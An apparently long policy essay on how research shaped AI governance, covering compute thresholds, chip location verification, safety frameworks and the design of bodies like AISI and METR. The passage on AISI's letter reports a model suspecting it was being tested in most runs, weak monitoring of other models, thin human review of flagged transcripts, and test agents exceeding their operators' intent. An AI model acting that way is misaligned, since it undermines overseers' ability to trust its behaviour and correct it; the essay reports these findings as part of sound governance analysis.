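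In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and more than 20 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which gave 10^26 training operations as an example of a threshold for regulation. They came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, and included Jade Leung, then at OpenAI. That October, President Biden's executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

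The research probably influenced the executive order, since both use the same number. But 10^26 was the first power of ten above the training compute of any model known at the time, so White House staff could have chosen it on their own. Politico linked RAND to the order, but no published draft shows who picked the figure.

In December 2023, EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25, so the EU threshold covered at least one model already on sale, while the American one covered only future models. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law.

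The influence of Biden's executive order on California law is easier to prove. SB 53 applies to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and the same words are in the order. The order is no longer in force, but its threshold has been law in California since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26.

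The threshold had critics throughout. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Two months earlier, Sara Hooker, one of Anderljung's co-authors, had argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Many newer models also improve their answers by using more compute after training, which the thresholds don't count.

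Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI defended training compute thresholds as a first filter, because developers can estimate compute before training starts and the thresholds exempt small companies. This is a good defence of laws that use compute to decide which companies must test their models or disclose information, but a weaker defence of MIRI's draft agreement, which would ban training above a threshold.

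### Chip location verification

In 2024, Reuel and colleagues explained why the thresholds would be hard to enforce and mentioned one proposed solution, chips that limit or report their own computations. They cited *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that the think tank CNAS had published that January. Later in 2024, Aarne and Asher Brass published *Location Verification for AI Chips* at the think tank IAPS. *Location Verification for AI Chips* focused on a narrower task, locating a chip from the timing of its replies.

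Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A bipartisan group that included Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, introduced a version in the House. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department six months to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Sellers would also have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. In July the administration's AI Action Plan proposed exploring the use of location features on advanced chips.

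Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said that its products should not contain kill switches or backdoors. It had a commercial reason to worry, since China's internet regulator had summoned the company that summer over possible tracking in chips sold there. Nevertheless, by the end of the year Nvidia had built optional software that could help customers locate their chips. A smuggler could also defeat the method by extracting the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies and having another device answer from a permitted country.

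The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill by March 2026. In early December, The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval for stricter chip controls, which Congress was considering as part of its annual defence bill. Location verification had therefore appeared in a White House plan and in a bill approved by committee, but it had apparently not become law.

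The think tanks probably had some influence on the bill, because it depends on locating chips cheaply and few other people had worked out how to do that. But news of chip smuggling gave Congress its own reason to act, and a physicist like Foster could have realized without reading either report that locating chips was possible.

### Company safety frameworks

The link between METR and Anthropic is the best documented. When Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, it thanked the evaluators who later became METR for originating the idea and said their framework had inspired its own. Anthropic itself decided to adopt the policy, but the policy included the evaluators' distinctive idea of matching safeguards to levels of dangerous ability.

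Governments then encouraged more AI companies to adopt safety policies. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked the leading developers to publish theirs, and in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. METR compared the published policies and listed their common elements, including tests for dangerous abilities, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development or deployment. Legislators could therefore say that a law would require what most of the leading companies already did.

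Researchers helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter asks companies to adopt a framework of this kind. Independent experts led the drafting. Yoshua Bengio chaired one working group, and Anderljung and Anka Reuel were vice-chairs of another, on how companies manage risk internally. This is strong evidence that people from GovAI and Stanford influenced the code, but hundreds of companies and other groups also commented on the drafts, so it is hard to say who influenced a particular point.

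After vetoing SB 1047, California governor Gavin Newsom convened a group led by scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Its June 2025 report recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of serious incidents. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, includes all three, and legislators credited the group with "sound principles" in the law's opening findings. The group also favoured assessment by outsiders, but the law only requires companies to describe their approach to it.

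That passage doesn't mention METR, whose influence on California's SB 53 was probably indirect. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they choose their own thresholds and decide what happens when a model crosses one. Companies that sign the EU code agree to continue only if they judge the risks acceptable, which is a version of the pause the evaluators proposed in 2023. The RAISE Act is similar to SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

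### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They warned that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they "remain highly uncertain" about this (Self, 2026). They added that clear evidence of AI improving itself might arrive only after the process had begun.

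Much of the letter's evidence is about AI doing AI research. The German commentary *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026) summarises the figures. OpenAI's average researcher was directing almost six working days of AI agents' labour each day, up from half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The letter also used a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit, of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. METR's result had reached the Prime Minister within weeks, through a government institute.

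Other figures concerned oversight. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. In AISI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. When AISI asked it to check transcripts of another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of the known safety violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's reasoning, which should have made the job easier.

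The letter covered hacking too. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster.

Burnham appeared before a committee of MPs the next day and asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The compact would have four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and AI that serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. AISI would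 publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the meeting dates as 14 and 15 December.

*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, reports that Burnham read the letter's main conclusion aloud to the MPs, including the words about uncertainty, so the letter clearly affected how he described the danger.

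It is much less clear that the letter caused the new policies. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that Burnham committed to pushing for safeguards after receiving the letter. But he had already promised, in a September speech to the United Nations, to use the G20 presidency to seek global principles for frontier AI (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). By then British officials had also threatened developers with legislation if they were not open about new models.

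Burnham also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, and his office credits those conversations alongside AISI's advice. A cyberattack that appeared to involve AI had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which explains the announcements on cyber defence better than the letter does. The government is also unlikely to have designed the Cabinet committee and the international agreement overnight. AISI may have influenced these plans through earlier private advice, but outsiders cannot see it. The published letter mainly shows that the Prime Minister wanted AISI's authority behind the plans.

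### Licensing, which nobody adopted

Proposals have also failed to become law despite good access to lawmakers. One was licensing, which would have required a company to get official permission before training or releasing a frontier model. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which suggested the 10^26 threshold, also discussed licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended a licensing agency to a Senate committee in May 2023, and RAND's Jeff Alstott said he shared a licensing proposal with congressional staff that spring. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a law centred on licensing.

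Congress did not pass the licensing proposal, and the EU, California and New York do not require such a licence. Three years later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress still had no consensus on AI rules and that the president opposed regulation.

The main obstacles to licensing were probably legal and political, rather than weaknesses in the researchers' technical case. Biden could demand reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950, but licensing needed a new law and probably a new agency. Licensing also had opponents who agreed on little else. Some feared it would slow American companies, and others feared it would protect the largest ones from competition.

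### The routes compared

| Route | Who used it | Example | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house advice | Government institute | AISI's letter | Strong for Burnham's warning, weak for the policies |
| Drafting help | University and nonprofit researchers | EU code of practice | Strong, because the drafters' names are public |
| Testimony and briefings | Think tanks, companies | Licensing | Good evidence of access, but no law followed |
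| Standards and voluntary policies | Nonprofit evaluators, think tanks | METR's proposal; RAND's security levels | Strong for companies, weaker for laws |
| Staff who move | Think tanks, companies | Ben Buchanan, from CSET to the White House | Good for access, uncertain for particular decisions |

In-house advice was the quickest route. The Prime Minister quoted AISI's letter to MPs a day after the date on it. By contrast, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that a July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. An institute inside government works for ministers first, and legislators who want to challenge ministers may need technical advice from elsewhere.

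Helping to draft laws and codes is a slower way to influence policy, but it leaves firmer commitments and a clearer record of who contributed. The EU code took about a year to write, and companies that sign it now have to show the AI Office how they follow it. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill and help write it, and the legislature names them in its public analyses, so their role is easier to trace than that of a researcher who advises a minister in private.

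Standards can spread without a vote. Companies adopted METR's idea two years before it appeared in law. In China, TC260's standard is only recommended, but companies in practice have to meet it before releasing a chatbot. Companies can also change a standard when they adopt it, as Google did with RAND's security levels.

Researchers who change jobs often carry an idea through several institutions. While working at a company, Leung helped write the paper that suggested the 10^26 threshold, then ran AISI's technical work and advised the Prime Minister. Reuel described the gap between AI rules and the available tools, then helped write one of the rules. In such cases, it is hard to separate the research's influence from the researcher's own.

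University groups contributed mainly through people and expert panels. Workshops played no visible part in any of these decisions, but it may be too early to judge their influence. The technical governance workshops at ICML only began in 2025, and the idea of locating chips took more than a year to get from a think tank's website to a bill.

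## How close to decision-makers should the work be?

Researchers who work close to decision-makers can see secret information, learn early which questions matter and get a result used within days. But those decision-makers can also discourage a topic, ask for milder wording or hold back a report. For example, Andy Burnham received AISI's November letter almost at once, but the public read it only because he asked AISI to publish it. If he had disliked its warning, AISI would still have needed the government's permission to release it.

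Researchers can sometimes be both close to decision-makers and independent of them. If a minister gets a report first, letting the researchers publish it a month later does the minister little harm. Making the minister wait for the published version leaves less time to prepare. Some protections for researchers therefore reduce closeness much more than others, and the word "independent" is too vague to guide an institution's design.

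### Six design choices

Whoever a body reports to can give it instructions, but who can change its job or close it depends on its legal basis. No law created AISI, so Burnham, the new prime minister, could move it to the Cabinet Office without new legislation. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes how he spread technology policy across government within days, to a mixed reception from experts. At the end of November, the web page announcing de Zoete and Burnikell's letter still described AISI as part of the department that Burnham had broken up.

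It matters who funds a body and for how long. A funder who decides every year can punish an unwelcome report sooner than one who has committed for five years. Protecting the head from dismissal also matters, because someone who can lose the job at any time may avoid a quarrel even when no one has made a threat. A power to compel access lets the body examine a model without the developer's consent, and a right to publish lets it release its findings without anyone's permission.

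In the table, "strong" means a body is well protected from outside pressure on that point. RAND, METR and the Stanford-led team behind the transparency index represent the three settings outside government.

| Body | Reporting line | Legal basis | Money | Head's job security | Power to compel access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Weak: Cabinet Office | Weak: no statute | Medium: government budget | Weak | None | Weak: needs clearance |
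| CAISSI | Weak: Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | Weak: no statute | Weak: small, voted yearly | Weak: two directors left in 2026 | None | Weak: officials can pause reports |
| EU AI Office | Weak: European Commission | Strong: AI Act | Medium: EU budget | Medium: career official | Strong | Weak: Commission decides |
| AI Office's scientific panel | Strong: takes no instructions | Strong: AI Act | Medium: relies on the Commission | Medium: two-year terms | Weak: must ask the office | Weak: secrecy rules |
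| Think tank (RAND) | Strong: own board | Strong: private nonprofit | Medium: donors and contracts | Medium: board decides | None | Strong for donated work, weak for Pentagon work |
| Nonprofit evaluator (METR) | Strong: own board | Strong: private nonprofit | Medium: donors | Medium: board decides | None | Medium: developers can redact |
| University group (transparency index) | Strong: university | Strong: university | Medium: grants | Strong with tenure | None | Strong |

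Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because a right to publish doesn't make up for having nothing to examine. The AI Office also shares its one great strength with the Commission, which can choose not to use its powers.

### The case for closeness

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* sets out the UK government's case for a state tester. It argues that governments need to understand AI better before they can regulate it well, and that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a university team that asks a chatbot for help with a weapon cannot compare the answer with what intelligence officers know about real plots.

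Timing is another reason to work close to decision-makers. A decision about a release may take days, and a researcher who learns of it from a newspaper is too late to influence it. The White House official who defended moving CAISSI's leaders made this argument.

There is also a democratic argument. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that a government answerable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. Voters can remove a government that ignores a warning, but they have no such power over METR or RAND.

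A testing body can be close to ministers without being close to anyone who can act on its findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies data and AI, argued in July 2026 that AISI had excellent technical staff but was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). AISI can warn the Prime Minister that a model is dangerous, but neither has a dedicated legal power to keep the model off the market. The AI Office's testers work for a body that has such a power.

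### The case for distance

A safety test is valuable to the public only if people can believe a reassuring result. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw, the testers always find it, and they publish reports only on flawed models. If nobody can block a report, a reader who sees none can be sure that the model passed. If officials block half the reports, a model without one has a one-in-nine chance of a serious flaw, and the reader has reason to doubt every such model because they can't tell which ones are flawed.

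People who favour distance disagree about whom to keep away from. The AI Now Institute worries mainly about companies. In its statement on AISI's name change, it warned that superficial checks could clear systems for national-security use before they were ready, and said that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists worries more about politicians.

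The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, is concerned about the security agencies. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* accepts that advanced AI deserves some of their attention, but objects that a few people increasingly decide who may use these models, on terms that outsiders cannot see. It lists capture, in which an institution comes to serve the interests it should be checking, as one of the likely results.

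### Which choices mattered in 2026

The US centre was a small unit of a standards agency, fairly far from power, but officials reportedly still told it to pause its public reports. An informal instruction was apparently enough because the centre had no statutory basis and no right to publish. Moving it to the White House or further from power would not provide either protection.

AISI's 17 days without early access had little to do with its place in the British government. Even if it had been fully independent of ministers, it would still have needed the same companies' consent. A power to compel access would have helped more, though the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. The danger was foreseeable, as researchers told MPs in July that the country could not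 depend on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A day later, another Commons committee warned that Britain might not be able to count "even on its allies".

AISI has published more awkward findings than one would expect given its weak protections. In August it reported that its own test agents had acted against real people and organisations. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then told Parliament about it in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), listing AISI beside OpenAI and Anthropic among the bodies whose agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. In the same statement, he used AISI's measurements of how quickly models' hacking skills were growing. AISI's evidence was used because it was close to ministers, and that closeness did not stop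 MPs from hearing about the embarrassing findings.

AISI's formal right to publish is no stronger than CAISI's, though. The clearest difference in 2026 was that British ministers were trying to draw attention to the risks of AI, while American officials were worried about what test results might reveal. The same weak rules would let a future British government keep AISI quiet, so its good record under sympathetic ministers is a poor reason to leave the rules unchanged.

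The AI Office differs because its legal power mattered. Although it sits deep inside the Commission, it could send formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic when it judged their voluntary answers inadequate. Its reporting line will matter more if its staff recommend a fine that the Commission's leaders would rather avoid.

METR has its own board and doesn't answer to a minister, but Anthropic could still redact the November assessment. Readers know about the redactions because METR had negotiated the right to disclose that they existed. An outside evaluator therefore needs a right to publish as much as a government institute does, but that right has to bind a company rather than a government.

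### Independence from whom?

An evaluator that leaves government still needs models to test and money to pay its staff. Developers control the models, and much of the funding comes from a few donors, who often have ties to those developers, as the dispute over Open Philanthropy's grants showed. Critics can fairly say that leaving government makes an evaluator depend on a company or a billionaire instead of a minister whom voters can remove.

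A statute does not solve this by itself. Parliament gave the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, its own law in 2022 so that it could work with little direction from ministers. In 2026 ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the chair leave the room.

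Industry can fund an institution without controlling it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is funded by fees from the firms it regulates, but the fees are compulsory, so firms cannot withdraw the money after a bad report. A compulsory levy on frontier developers could fund testing in the same way. Gifts from those companies would be much riskier, because the companies might base future gifts on the findings.

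### Putting the US centre into law

The House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to establish the centre by statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice its 2026 budget.

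Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many critical technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman promised to revisit the funding, but the measure was still a bill in November.

A statute would prevent an administration from abolishing the centre on its own. The multi-year authorisation would not guarantee funding, because Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending laws. The terms that Roll Call describes would not have prevented the pause in June, because they cover the centre's existence, money and staff but not its right to publish. Congress could also require the centre to publish each evaluation within a fixed time, except for details that would help an attacker.

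Protecting the director would be harder. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two federal boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although the law allowed their removal only for cause. A duty to publish might last longer, because it would also bind a new director.

### A statute for AISI

"Statutory footing" can mean very different things. The Labour government once promised to put AISI on one in a reply to a parliamentary committee. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. Such a law could make AISI harder to close without giving it the power to demand models from developers.

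Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in 2024 but had introduced no legislation on them by October 2026. Ministers had gained a power to regulate AI safety, aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, but had not used it.

The proposals differ most over whether the tester should also be the regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. Its plan would still place the regulator under a government department, so the reporting line would change little. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could demand access, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that no single body coordinates AI regulation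 and calls for a new oversight body that would cover the whole supply chain.

Merging AISI's work with regulation would put its engineers beside the people who can act on their results. It could also end the informal side of AISI's work. Companies now tell AISI about weaknesses partly so it can help fix them, and they would have less reason to volunteer a weakness to a body that could fine them for it. A separate regulator would preserve some of the companies' trust in AISI, but it would need its own technical staff or a right to use AISI's results. If it had that right, companies would soon be as wary of AISI as of the regulator.

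The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the missing access power, the lack of independent checks on companies' claims, and the lack of a power to stop a release. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is more cautious. It says a frontier regulator may eventually be needed, but that safety standards and the science of the risks are still immature. It mentions the option of giving ministers interim powers, which would be quick but would leave the decision to politicians.

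Narayan defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In a letter to Byrne the next month, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was considering the "full range of potential interventions".

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, is a model for a body that is close to ministers but hard to silence. The law gives it access to the government information it needs and requires it to publish its forecasts, and the Chancellor cannot dismiss its chair without the consent of a Commons committee. AISI would keep its access to the Prime Minister under a similar law. The publishing requirement would need an exception for dangerous details, and someone other than the minister would have to decide when the exception applied.

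### Audits and licensed verifiers

Lawmakers can also require companies to give outsiders access. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike METR, an auditor under such a law doesn't depend on a company's goodwill for access.

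A federal version, the FRONTIER Act, is before Congress. Obernolte introduced it that same month with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident and pressed for a committee session in September. But *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

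Passing a federal AI law may require giving up state ones. An earlier draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress passed a similar override in 2027 and it covered audits, Illinois's audits might not start on time.

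Ajeya Cotra's objection to opaque judgments also applies to audits, because AI auditors have few agreed rules to check against. A yearly audit is also slow for an industry in which Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all appeared between April and September 2026. Each extra person with deep access also gives thieves another way to steal a model. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* supports outside evaluation but calls for common rules to guard against model theft and tampering.

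*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that the government license private firms to oversee AI developers. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and require each developer to hire a licensed firm. The firms would compete to find better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that did poor work.

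Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a milder British version. AISI would help set requirements for testing AI in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that met them. They admit that this would go beyond AISI's current remit and need a political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff.

Developers may choose the most lenient verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. To guard against this, a government could assign verifiers to developers and repeat a sample of the tests itself. It would need its own engineers for this, so private verifiers would reduce a public institute's work but not replace the institute.

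### An inside team with outside checkers

Another way to get both closeness and independence is to assign them to different groups. An inside team sees confidential information and briefs officials, and an outside panel checks its work. The EU has done this since June 2026 with the AI Office and its scientific panel.

In the European pair, the panel is the weaker body, because the office can refuse its requests for information and the Commission does not have to act on its alerts.

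The United States has a firmer arrangement for accident investigation. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Transportation Department in 1974. The board investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot regulate airlines. The department must reply to each recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. A similar deadline for the Commission would leave the decision with officials but make it awkward for them to ignore a warning.

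In Britain, a few outside scientists with security clearance could read AISI's full reports and say publicly whether the published versions were fair, much as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Ministers would still get private briefings, and AISI's staff would have an ally in disputes over wording. The hardest part would be finding the scientists, because few people who can judge a frontier evaluation also have the clearance, which can require ten years' residence, and have not recently worked for a developer.
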